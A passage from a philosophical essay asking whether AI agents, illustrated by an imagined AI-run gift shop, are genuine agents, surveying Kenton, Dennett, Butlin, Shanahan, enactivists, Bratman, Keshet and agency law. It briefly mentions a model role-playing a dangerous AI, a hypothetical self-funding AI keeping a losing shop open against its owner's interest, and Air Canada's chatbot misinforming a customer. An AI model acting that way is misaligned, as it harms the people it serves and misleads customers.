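A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems that learn by trial and error. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

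An AI agent whose language model has fixed weights might still qualify as an agent. Kenton and colleagues note that we can easily tell a person, in ordinary language, that the consequences of an action have changed. A language model can receive the same information in its context window, and the system may then act differently with no change to the weights. An experiment would have to show whether it does so in pursuit of a goal.

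### When a supplier doubles its price

Suppose an AI agent runs a small gift shop. It buys candles at £4 each and sells 20 a week at £9, for a weekly profit of £100. The supplier then doubles the price to £8, and the scaffold adds the new invoice to the text the model reads. If the shop kept charging £9, it would make only £20 a week. At £13, it would sell 12 candles a week and make £60.

An AI agent that is tracking profit might raise the price to about £13, look for another supplier or use the shelf for something more profitable. One that repeats its usual order and price every Monday is like the rock in the pipe, and the owner will soon notice. It is harder to spot an agent that is merely continuing a pattern from its training text, which describes many shopkeepers who raise their prices when their costs rise. That agent might also charge £13. To tell the difference, the owner has to vary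 the consequences of a price rise.

| Change | If it is tracking profit | If it is repeating "costs rise, so prices rise" |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier doubles its price, and customers will pay more | Raises the price | Raises the price |
| Supplier doubles its price, but a rival next door charges £9 | Keeps to £9 or stops selling candles | Raises the price |
| Supplier doubles its price, but the owner covers the increase | Keeps to £9 | Raises the price |
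| Supplier's price stays the same, but customers will now pay more | Raises the price | Keeps to £9 |

The third case cuts the link between the supplier's price and the shop's profit, much as Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. In every case, the AI agent has to receive the relevant news. If the scaffold doesn't pass on news of the rival, a bad decision may be due to missing information rather than a missing goal.

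Human managers also rely on rules of thumb and might get one of these cases wrong, so the result is a matter of degree, and researchers can use simulated businesses to measure how closely a system keeps to its goal. A critic could object that familiar patterns might produce every correct answer in the table, since training text also describes shopkeepers who match their rivals. For Dennett, a system that passed every such test by relying on patterns would be tracking profit, because no further fact about it could make that attribution false. Someone who disagrees has to appeal to something other than what the system would do, perhaps how it came to behave that way.

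### How the system learned to act

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system is an agent depends on its history. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that actions come from internal states that have gained control of behaviour through learning. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is an agent on this theory, because it has learned to use a visual state that indicates the pellets.

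Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too broad, because AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, also meets them. It learned to output "panda" when its internal state indicated a panda, but it doesn't pursue a goal. Its engineers trained it with supervised learning, in which each example comes with the correct answer, and its output for one picture didn't affect which picture came next.

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a score instead of a correct answer, and its outputs affect what it faces next. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the game score. For each possible action, the program estimates the total reward that will follow, written Q. After each move, it corrects that estimate in the direction of this error:

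R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

R is the immediate reward and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the program estimates the value of a step towards a door at 2 and gets no immediate reward for taking it, but the best next action has a value of 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the estimate for the step goes up. Over many games, the estimates rise for the earlier moves that made the reward possible. The program then steps towards doors because of what they lead to, which Butlin calls instrumental behaviour. In his view, an agent must have learned to act through a process sensitive to instrumental value.

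Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent after its training ends, because the same history explains what it does. He also holds that engineers could use supervised learning to build a copy that makes all the same moves but is not an agent. Here he disagrees with Dennett, since the intentional stance would predict the original and the copy equally well. The history matters to an owner if it suggests that the copy will fail in unfamiliar situations. But if the copy never fails, it is hard to see what the owner would learn by being told that only the original is an agent.

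Butlin concludes that a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because during training its predictions never affected the text it received next. To use words as a means to an end, it would need training in which its outputs affect later inputs, and some way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

Engineers now train many language models in roughly this way. A model makes a series of tool calls, each result changes the text it receives, and its reward depends on how the task turns out. Butlin's argument implies that these models are serious candidates for agency. The case is weaker if the training scores only single replies. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he goes further and argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may be able to act for reasons.

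His argument doesn't settle what goal such a shopkeeper would have. If its goals come from training, it may aim to finish tasks in ways that earned high scores there, and pursue the shop's profit only because its instructions make that the task.

### Answers that shift with the wording

A manager who thinks umbrellas waste shelf space will usually say so however the owner words the question. A language model may agree that umbrellas waste space, then agree that they deserve more space when the question is worded differently. List discusses the objection that such inconsistent answers don't reflect any stable internal state. The objection is serious even on Dennett's own terms, because attributing a belief about umbrellas to the model is useless if no such belief predicts both answers.

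List replies with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who think it is "largely an empirical matter" whether these systems have beliefs. The systems' training may reward only good predictions of text, but an accurate picture of the world could help with that, just as it helps a person work out how to get from Prague to Toronto. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found representations of space and time inside language models that held up when they varied the prompts. A stable representation isn't yet a belief that guides an order for umbrellas, but it does show that a model's answers can change without everything inside the model changing.

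An owner could test the shopkeeper by giving it the same sales figures in ten differently worded reports and comparing its orders. If the orders change with the wording, the wording predicts them better than any belief about umbrellas does. If the orders agree, the belief helps explain them. The agreement need not be perfect, since people's answers also depend on how a question is worded. The result might also vary by subject, since a system could have stable beliefs about its stock and none about its customers' taste in art.

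### Playing the part of a shopkeeper

A system that answers consistently might still only be playing a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot's instructions describe a character and the model continues the text as that character would. They compare the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part, because it never fully settles on one character.

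Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers, so it can't have been thinking of either one from the start. They conclude that there is no true self behind the characters, only "role-play all the way down".

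*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provides some evidence for the imitation behind this picture. The researchers estimated which training texts most influenced particular replies. When an early version of their AI assistant played a dangerous AI, the texts that most influenced the 52-billion-parameter model were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. The researchers took this as support for imitation, but noted that many different mechanisms could produce role play.

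On this account, the AI agent in the gift shop plays a character who wants to make a profit, in both its words and its tool calls, but has no interest in profit itself. The orders are real, though, and Shanahan and colleagues grant that once a system can affect the world, the difference between acting for itself and playing someone who does starts to look "a little moot". They point out that a person who has sent real money to a fraudulent chatbot would take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a role.

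A supporter of Dennett can add that a well-sustained role explains behavior just as a belief does. The owner predicts what the shopkeeper will order by asking what the character knows and wants. A human actor playing a part also has personal goals that affect what the actor does. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that there is nobody behind the model's characters, no such rival goals exist, and the character's goals may be the best explanation available.

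This reply depends on how well the system sustains the role. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a conversation can gradually overwrite the original character, so a customer might persuade the shopkeeper to become someone who gives everything away. Saved notes can help, and they observe that a chatbot playing 20 questions could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden note. Similarly, a shopkeeper that records its budget and checks it before each order doesn't have to decide the budget again in the next conversation.

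Their argument also mainly concerns models that have only been trained to predict text, the first stage of training. They say further training may start to break down the distinction between a model and its characters, though they would still not take the model's apparent desires literally. The models in today's AI agents have had much more of that training.

None of these replies refutes Shanahan and colleagues' claim that a chatbot acts but does not act "for itself". The AI shopkeeper might keep pursuing profit every time its suppliers changed and still have nothing of its own to lose if the shop closed.

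## The view that only self-maintaining beings are agents

Some philosophers and biologists hold that an agent has to keep itself in existence through what it does, as living things do, so that acting badly can harm it. They would say that the AI running the gift shop was never an agent. If the shop closes, its owner may lose her savings, and a human manager would lose her job. The AI has no savings or job to lose, and the owner can keep its files on a disk until she opens another shop.

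Many people who hold this view are enactivists, who explain minds by starting from living bodies and their activity rather than from computation. They can accept that attributing beliefs and goals to the AI shopkeeper lets us predict what it will order, but they ask where the goals come from. A chess program aims at checkmate because its programmers chose that target, whereas a hungry fox looks for food because it will otherwise die.

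*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gave this view a definition that several later writers have built on. The paper compares earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and finds that they share the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. But most of those definitions use words such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them, and these are as hard to explain as "agent". The paper therefore sets three conditions for agency, which it calls individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

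### The three conditions

Individuality means that an agent marks itself off from its surroundings. People might call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only because they find it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living thing avoids this by making its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that an organism has its own identity, while an artefact gets its identity from people.

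Interactional asymmetry means that an agent is the source of what it does. It needn't supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. It needn't have the most influence on events either. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who slips both fall under gravity, and their falls look almost the same in physical terms. The difference is that the diver changed the conditions under which she and the world affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, the idea is:

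dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q stands for the conditions that govern how they affect each other, such as solid ground under the diver's feet. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The last one breaks the symmetry, because for a certain time the system's own state changes some of the conditions (p). The diver's muscles take her from standing to falling, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers often have some choice about what counts as a condition, so the equations don't yet give an automatic test.

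Normativity means that an agent can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet has no such standard, because it can't fail to obey gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because she doesn't make them to meet any standard. In living things, the standard comes from what Barandiaran and colleagues call precariousness. An organism falls apart unless it keeps working to hold itself together, so some events are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching.

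An agent has to meet all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual with a need, and the warmth meets that need, but its mother is acting and the kitten is not.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar counts as an agent on this view. Its chemistry makes the parts that keep the chemistry going, including the membrane that forms its boundary. Without any map of where the sugar is, the bacterium detects whether the concentration around it is rising or falling and changes how often its flagella (the rotating threads that drive it) switch direction, so it tends to end up where there is more sugar. It is therefore the source of the movement, unlike a bacterium that a current carries into the sugar. The movement also succeeds or fails by the bacterium's own standard, because its chemistry stops without nutrients.

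Barandiaran and colleagues think that things other than organisms can be agents. Their full definition requires a network of processes in which each one depends on another, makes another possible, and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep it going. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this kind of organisation from the simplest cells up to human autonomy.

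Habits help explain why people pursue goals that do nothing for their survival. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe a person as a mesh of habits that lasts because the person keeps acting on them. A philosopher who struggles to get a paragraph right is maintaining an identity as a philosopher, though failing would not threaten their survival.

### Does bankruptcy matter to the shopkeeper?

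The AI shopkeeper does badly on individuality. Engineers assemble its model, scaffold and tools, technicians keep the servers running, and the shopkeeper does nothing to make or repair any of these. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the model, the model that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The shopkeeper's saved notes are the best example of self-production, since it writes them and they shape what it does later, but they are a small part of the system.

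It does better as a source of activity. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model, which only responds to prompts, to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They grant that a scaffold partly overcomes this, because the model's earlier output becomes part of what it later responds to. A shopkeeper that writes itself a note on Monday to reorder candles on Friday has changed the conditions under which it will act then, much as the diver changed hers.

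The example of the closed shop concerns normativity. The engineers chose the standard for training the model, and the owner chose profit as the shop's goal. If the shop goes bankrupt, the landlord will pursue whoever signed the lease, while the same model goes on answering other companies' customers. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, points out that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm as often as they like without affecting how well it works. News of falling sales may lead the AI shopkeeper to order less, as it would a worried manager, but the owner bears the loss.

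A human manager also works to targets that someone else sets. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they accept that norms may come from society, as long as the individual adopts them and is affected by meeting or missing them. A manager who ruins a shop may lose her income and her belief that she is good at her work. The AI agent might save a note that it lost £400 on candles and order more carefully next time. But if the owner then deleted the note, it would be hard to name a standard of the agent's own by which it would be worse off.

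Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that language models can often find mistakes in their own answers when asked, but don't notice them otherwise. They take this as a sign that the models lack norms of their own. This is weak evidence, because an engineer can program the software around the model to prompt it to check for mistakes after every step, and nobody would say that this change alone gave the system norms of its own. Their stronger arguments concern how a system came to have its standards and what happens to it when it fails to meet them.

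### A library that talks

In describing language models, Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish between actions, which an agent defines from within, and operations, which an outsider interprets as means to some end. They use "task" as a neutral word for something a person can do as an action and a machine can do as an operation. On their account, refunding Maria was a task that the AI agent performed as an operation.

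Barandiaran and Almendros call a system like ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it can carry out long sequences of operations without help but doesn't set its own norms. It is an interlocutor because it converses and stands between its users and the body of human writing. They also call it a "library-that-talks". People with purposes wrote the texts in the library, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour. Further training keeps that output within what people find sensible. This explains how a system without purposes could plan an order of candles. Barandiaran and Almendros don't mean to belittle it, and they object that writers who dismiss language models as mere statistics ignore what the models can do.

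Jaeger is more dismissive. He wants to rename the field of artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry" and to replace "AI agent" with "algorithm". Like Barandiaran and colleagues, he argues partly from self-manufacture, but he adds that an organism has no division between software and hardware. A cell's genes carry the code for the enzymes that read the genes, so the cell's "software" builds the machinery that runs it. A program doesn't build the computer it runs on, and putting it in a robot wouldn't change this, because people would still have to supply the sensors and motors. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a real agent, or doesn't act at all.

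He concedes that programs can simulate self-producing systems and that researchers have known this for decades. But he says current AI systems don't work this way, and he doubts that a simulation could capture everything about a living thing.

### Why staying alive might help with running a shop

Jaeger thinks even an owner who only wants her candles sold should care what the AI shopkeeper is, because he believes that systems with nothing at stake can't cope with what he calls a large world, in which most problems come without a clear definition. For example, suppose the shop's candle sales fall in November. The cause might be roadworks, a draught by the door, a new scent that gives people headaches, or a sad event in the town that has put people off shopping. Before the manager can solve the problem, she has to work out which of countless facts are relevant.

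Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can fully determine what is relevant. If a program chooses what to consider by searching a list of candidates, something must already have limited that list. If another search did so, it needed its own list, and so on without end. They say living things avoid this regress because they have goals of their own, which make some things matter to them. The same water matters differently to different organisms. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, must drill through it as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body.

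The argument needs six premises, and not all of them are the kind that an experiment could check.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Running a shop involves facts and options that nobody can list in advance | Empirical, and plausible |
| Living things can pick out what matters in such conditions | Empirical, and well supported |
| An algorithm can only work within a frame that its code and data already define | Partly empirical, but depends on what "already define" means |
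| Nothing is relevant to a system without goals of its own | Conceptual |
| Only a system that must work to stay in existence has goals of its own | Conceptual, and disputed |
| Current AI systems don't have to work to stay in existence | Empirical, and true of ordinary AI agents |

The argument depends heavily on the premise about frames. A language model could infer from its training text that a draught might put off customers, without anyone having written a rule for it. Jaeger replies that all such connections were already in the training data, even if no person could have found them. If that makes the model's world "small", a small world may still contain most of what a shopkeeper needs.

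The search need not be endless, because it stops once a starting point comes from elsewhere. Evolution gave the bacterium mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins, so it never had to search for those mechanisms. Training may have given language models a comparable start. Jaeger and colleagues answer that ready-made rules of thumb help only if the system can tell that a new situation resembles the old ones, which again requires picking out what is relevant. They think organisms manage this by constantly testing rival strategies against each other and adjusting their goals. But they would still have to show that a machine couldn't do something similar without being at risk.

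### Three replies

Critics can object that the view defines machines out of agency. If "agent" means something that maintains itself, the AI shopkeeper isn't one, but that is a fact about the word rather than the shopkeeper. Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial defence, since they arrived at their conditions by considering familiar cases such as the diver and the tremor, leave room for agents that aren't alive, and say their definition may need revising. Jaeger's defence is weaker because he builds self-manufacture into the "natural agency" that he says algorithms lack.

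The familiar cases also support only part of the definition. They show that an action must be guided by some goal of the system's own, but not that such a goal can only come from self-maintenance. Dennett could explain the tremor case just as well by saying that no belief or desire of the patient's predicts it. Gardner and Baulin avoid some of this dispute by using "agentic" for AI agents and "agential" for self-maintaining systems.

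Companies are another hard case, because they seem to act but have no metabolism. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that the enactive approach can count groups of people, and people combined with machines, as agents. The shop as a whole might then be an agent even if the AI that manages it is only a part of it.

The most interesting reply is to give the AI shopkeeper a need. Suppose it must pay for its own computing from the shop's revenue, and the scaffold stops calling the model when the account is empty. Sales then pay for computing, computing produces orders, orders bring in stock, and stock makes sales possible. Each process depends on another and would eventually stop without it, which is close to the network that Barandiaran and colleagues describe.

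Defenders of this view exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside. They could object that the system's need isn't its own, because the owner wrote the cut-off rule and can waive it. A kitten depends on its mother for warmth, but the need is still the kitten's own, because the mother didn't invent it and can't cancel it.

A second objection is that an AI shopkeeper that runs out of money can start again next year from the same files. This is less decisive, because some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores, and the owner could arrange to delete the only copy of the files. A budget therefore seems to meet part of what the view requires, though the shopkeeper would still need money only because somebody enforces a rule. The owner might regret this arrangement, because a shopkeeper that had to earn its own running costs could keep a hopeless shop open when closing it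 would save her money.

### What success would count against the view

No performance could refute the claim that agents must maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues say that evidence from behaviour alone is much weaker than evidence about how a system is organised. An AI agent could run a chain of shops for 20 years and still fail their conditions for agency, if engineers kept it running and its goals came from outside the system.

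Jaeger's claim about ability is easier to test. He says that algorithms can't compete with people at tasks that require choosing goals, using common sense in context, handling ambiguous or misleading information, or seeing a problem in a new way. To test this, an owner could open a shop in an unfamiliar town and give the AI agent what a human manager would have, such as the post, the local paper and a view of the street. She shouldn't give it a report of sales and stock, because whoever chose the figures would already have decided some of what was relevant. The agent might notice that nobody in town wants gifts but everyone asks where to get a zip mended, and turn the shop into a repair business.

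If AI agents did this about as well as competent managers, in many towns and without people narrowing the problem for them, Jaeger's claim would be false, and so would the idea that coping with an open-world role depends on having something to lose. Jaeger and colleagues allow that programs can superficially mimic the way organisms pick out what matters, so they could call this mimicry too, but they would then have to name a situation where the mimicry fails. If there were none, "mimicry" would describe where the ability came from, and the owner would have no reason to expect worse results from it.

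An AI agent's failure would be weaker evidence for the view than its success would be against it. AI managers have made some odd judgements in real shops, but a missing tool, a lost note or small errors that add up can cause those as easily as having nothing at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an AI baker that is 98% accurate and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a job takes 50 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of going right, the whole job will go right only about 36% of the time, whether or not the baker has anything to lose.

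## The view that an agent must be able to answer for its commitments

In its last message, the support line told Maria that her £60 was on its way. If an employee had written that and the money never came, Maria could ask why, and the employee would owe her an explanation and probably a call to the bank. Some philosophers think the kind of agency a job needs consists in making commitments, acting for reasons and being answerable for what one does. They can accept that a hungry fox is a simpler kind of agent, even though it can't make promises.

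### Intentions that settle later choices

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains commitment through intentions. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide everything as it comes up. One reason is that thinking takes time, and they may have little of it later. Another is that people need to coordinate with each other and make their own plans fit together. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, his wife can plan to meet him at the airport.

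The intention gives him a problem to solve, which is how to get from the hotel to the airport. Intentions also rule out some solutions. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so he compares only a taxi and a bus that would leave after the visit. Bratman calls this role of intentions a "filter of admissibility".

People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. Suppose a woman on her way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. She might choose the quartet if she thought it over, but doing so takes effort and could be disruptive, especially if the rest of her evening depends on the theatre. Bratman argues that she can reasonably carry on even if reconsidering would have changed her mind. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best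 given what one now knows. Bratman thinks this comparison understates how much people need stable intentions.

In the gift shop, a manager might agree on Monday to take 20 mugs from a local potter on Saturday. On Wednesday another supplier offers similar mugs for £1 less each. If the manager has an intention in Bratman's sense, she will already have cleared a shelf and set the money aside. She won't reconsider the order to save £20, but she will if the potter's kiln breaks down and the potter can't deliver.

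Sticking to a plan doesn't show that she cares about the goal behind it. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, argued in 1971 that persons also care which of their desires move them to act. A drug addict may want the drug but also want not to act on that desire. When he acts on it anyway, his will isn't free because, according to notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College, it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasted this addict with a "wanton", who may reason well about how to satisfy his desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act.

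Frankfurt's wanton is an agent but not a person. An AI shopkeeper could plan skilfully for profit and still be a wanton if it has no view about whether profit is worth pursuing. The owner might not mind until she tells it to sell a candle that has been catching fire, which a good manager would refuse to do.

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) later connected planning with this kind of self-government. He argues that the practical benefits of consistent and stable plans don't fully explain why a planner should keep to them in a particular case. The planner should also keep to them, he says, because doing so is part of governing oneself over time.

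### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be answerable in this way. The argument concerns transformer-based systems, which include most current language models, and it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
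3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own, so they lack that free will.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise is the least controversial. We blame a man for deceiving someone on purpose because the deception expresses a commitment he made, but we don't blame him in the same way for knocking someone over during an epileptic seizure.

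The second premise uses "intentionality" in the philosophical sense of being about something. When a woman sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the room is really at 18°C, the thermometer is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way the woman would be if there were no dog.

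The other half of this premise is that an agent must own its commitments. Someone who promises to pay Maria understands that they are bound to do so. They can tell later whether they have paid her, and can stand by the promise or admit that they should never have made it. Keshet thinks a system whose words have meaning only for others has no standpoint from which to do any of this.

The conclusion follows from the other three premises without the third. The third premise serves to clarify that by free will Keshet means acting for reasons and taking responsibility for what one does, which doesn't require being exempt from the laws of physics.

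Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet supports it partly with two older arguments. John Searle argued that following rules for handling symbols isn't enough for understanding them, and Stevan Harnad argued that symbols defined only by other symbols never connect with the world. A model trained only on text seems to have only symbols of that kind. Keshet adds that models with cameras or microphones often rely on patterns in text instead of what those devices supply. That may be true, but engineers could reduce this fault, so it can't rule out that such a system will someday have meanings of its own.

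Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. Keshet says that models don't generate text by sampling during training. That is true while they learn to predict text, but not when engineers later reward them for the results of their own tool calls. "Statistical regularities in language use" therefore no longer fully describes what training rewards, though such rewards don't prove that a model owns its promises.

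### Why a random promise isn't a choice

Keshet's title refers to how a model produces its words. Suppose Maria's AI agent is about to write how many days the bank will need, and the model gives "five" a probability of 70%, "seven" 20% and "ten" 10%. The number Maria reads depends on a setting that engineers control.

| How the software picks the word | "five" | "seven" | "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
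| Draws at random from the model's probabilities | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Always takes the most probable word | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Draws at a temperature of 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Draws from the two most probable words only | 78% | 22% | 0% |

Temperature is a number T that makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. When T is 0.5, it squares them, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, so "five" gets 0.49 / 0.54, or about 91%.

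On every setting but the second, Maria could ask the same question twice and get two different answers. Keshet says this happens because each answer is a random draw from a learned distribution, not because the system weighs the alternatives and settles on one. Randomness, on this view, makes an output harder to predict but doesn't make anyone its author. The argument also applies to models that write out several lines of reasoning and then select an answer, because the software selects by frequency or by a score, and nothing in the process recognises one answer as better supported than another.

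List, who is much more open to free will in machines, agrees that unpredictability isn't what matters. He dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but it is still his choice. He also discusses Martin Luther, who allegedly told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett accepted that Luther could not have done otherwise, but thought the act was free because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but not without giving up his values. On either reading, Luther is a model of commitment because he was so unlikely to say anything else.

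But if randomness can't create a choice, it can't rule one out either. An engineer could remove the random draw by switching the software to the second setting, and this would hardly add or remove an agent. The point about sampling defeats one bad argument for agency in language models, but Keshet has to rely on the claims about meaning and ownership to show that they have none.

### What functionalists and compatibilists say

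Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so it doesn't matter whether neurons or microchips play it. Bratman's account suits them because he explains commitment by the roles that intentions play in thought and action and by the norms that govern intentions. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied this account to software in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, which sets out an architecture for artificial agents with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions.

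In this design, one component looks for ways to carry out existing plans and another looks for new opportunities. A filter blocks options that conflict with what the agent already intends. Since a good agent must sometimes change its plans, a second mechanism can override the filter in conditions that the designer specifies. If this mechanism is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders everything and its plans are useless, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent keeps following its plans even when circumstances have changed.

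An engineer could build something similar into the gift shop's scaffold. The scaffold would record the promise to the potter, block any order that used up the money for the mugs, and reconsider the deal only if the potter cancelled or switching would save more than £100. The cheaper supplier's offer would save £20, so the shop would keep the deal. A functionalist could say that the whole system, though not the language model alone, then has a commitment to the potter.

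Keshet replies that matching a person's outward behavior doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a weak reply to functionalists, who consider how a system's internal states work together as well as its inputs and outputs. Keshet can still insist that no arrangement of internal roles is enough without meaning for the system itself. Functionalists will ask what this meaning adds to the right roles, and why anyone should think people have it. Neither side can settle the disagreement by observing how the system runs a shop.

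Keshet does give an example that an owner could check. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but we can confront a hypocrite with what he said last week and expect it to bother him. An owner could show the shopkeeper its old promise and see whether its orders change, and whether they stay changed after the reminder is gone.

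Compatibilists, who believe that free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything, raise a different objection. They made up almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites. Many of them think an action is free if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard and says that language models fail it because statistical correlations govern what they do.

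That contrast is doubtful. As List's comparison with neurons suggests, a low-level description of a system and a description in terms of reasons can both be true. If Maria's AI agent passed the test with the changed delivery date, it responded to a reason in at least a modest sense. Keshet also requires the system to recognise the reason as a reason. List says that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Great apes probably have free will without that capacity, and an AI agent might too.

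### Companies make promises without a brain

A company seems to be the best counterexample to Keshet. It has no brain, and no experiences apart from those of its members, but it promises to pay suppliers and people blame it when it doesn't pay. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in a 2011 book that suitably organised groups are agents with beliefs and desires of their own. In List's summary, such groups meet the same functional conditions as other agents, but do so on "social as opposed to electronic hardware". He also cites Kendy Hess, who concludes that companies act for their own reasons, act freely and are morally responsible.

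If they are right, then either a thing can hold commitments without a mind like ours, or companies have never really promised anything. The second is hard to believe of a firm that has paid its debts for a century while its entire staff has changed several times.

Keshet could answer that a company's intentionality comes from its members. The directors know what a debt is, and when a supplier complains, someone understands the complaint and acts on it. An AI agent has nobody inside it to understand such things. This difference is real, but it changes the argument. Commitments would then require only that people in the right roles understand them, rather than a single mind, and the AI shopkeeper's owner and engineers might fill those roles for the shop as a whole.

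Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom rather than asking what is inside the machine. Brandom holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. Speakers keep track of what each of them has said and whether they were entitled to say it. On this view, being committed means having a position in that practice, where others can demand reasons from you and penalise you, and you bear the consequences. A company has such a position. Fenoglio thinks a language model doesn't, and that making it more capable wouldn't give it one, though he leaves open whether future institutions could.

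This explains why a company can make a promise but a chatbot, however capable, can't. But Fenoglio goes too far when he says that an output no human reads has no standing in communication. Nobody at the clothes shop read the tool call that refunded Maria, but it still transferred £60. He would probably answer that the people who put the system to work remain responsible for the consequences, which is also roughly the legal position.

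### How an agent binds a principal

In law, an agent is someone who can change a principal's legal position. If the owner of the gift shop tells her manager to order candles and he signs for them in the shop's name, the contract is between the shop and the supplier, and the manager doesn't normally owe the money.

Lawyers call the owner's permission actual authority. She can also be bound by apparent authority, which depends on what she has led outsiders to believe. Suppose she privately forbids orders above £500 but lets her manager deal with suppliers as managers usually do. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can generally hold the shop to a £600 order, and the owner can discipline the manager for ignoring her. If the shop isn't bound, the supplier may be able to sue the manager for claiming authority he didn't have.

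This system assumes that the agent is a person who can owe duties to both sides. Software can't, so the law has traditionally treated it as an instrument and its output as the act of whoever deployed it. When a car park's machine sells a ticket, for example, the car park has made the sale. That was easy to accept when people had written every reply the machine could give, but it is less obvious with a language model, which can generate a promise to a customer that nobody at the company has thought of.

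### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tested the idea before the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already flown. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it.

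Moffatt bought tickets there and back, and applied within days. After months of emails, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline hadn't put it in those terms, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a fixed page or a conversation. The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, because companies regularly answer for what their staff tell customers.

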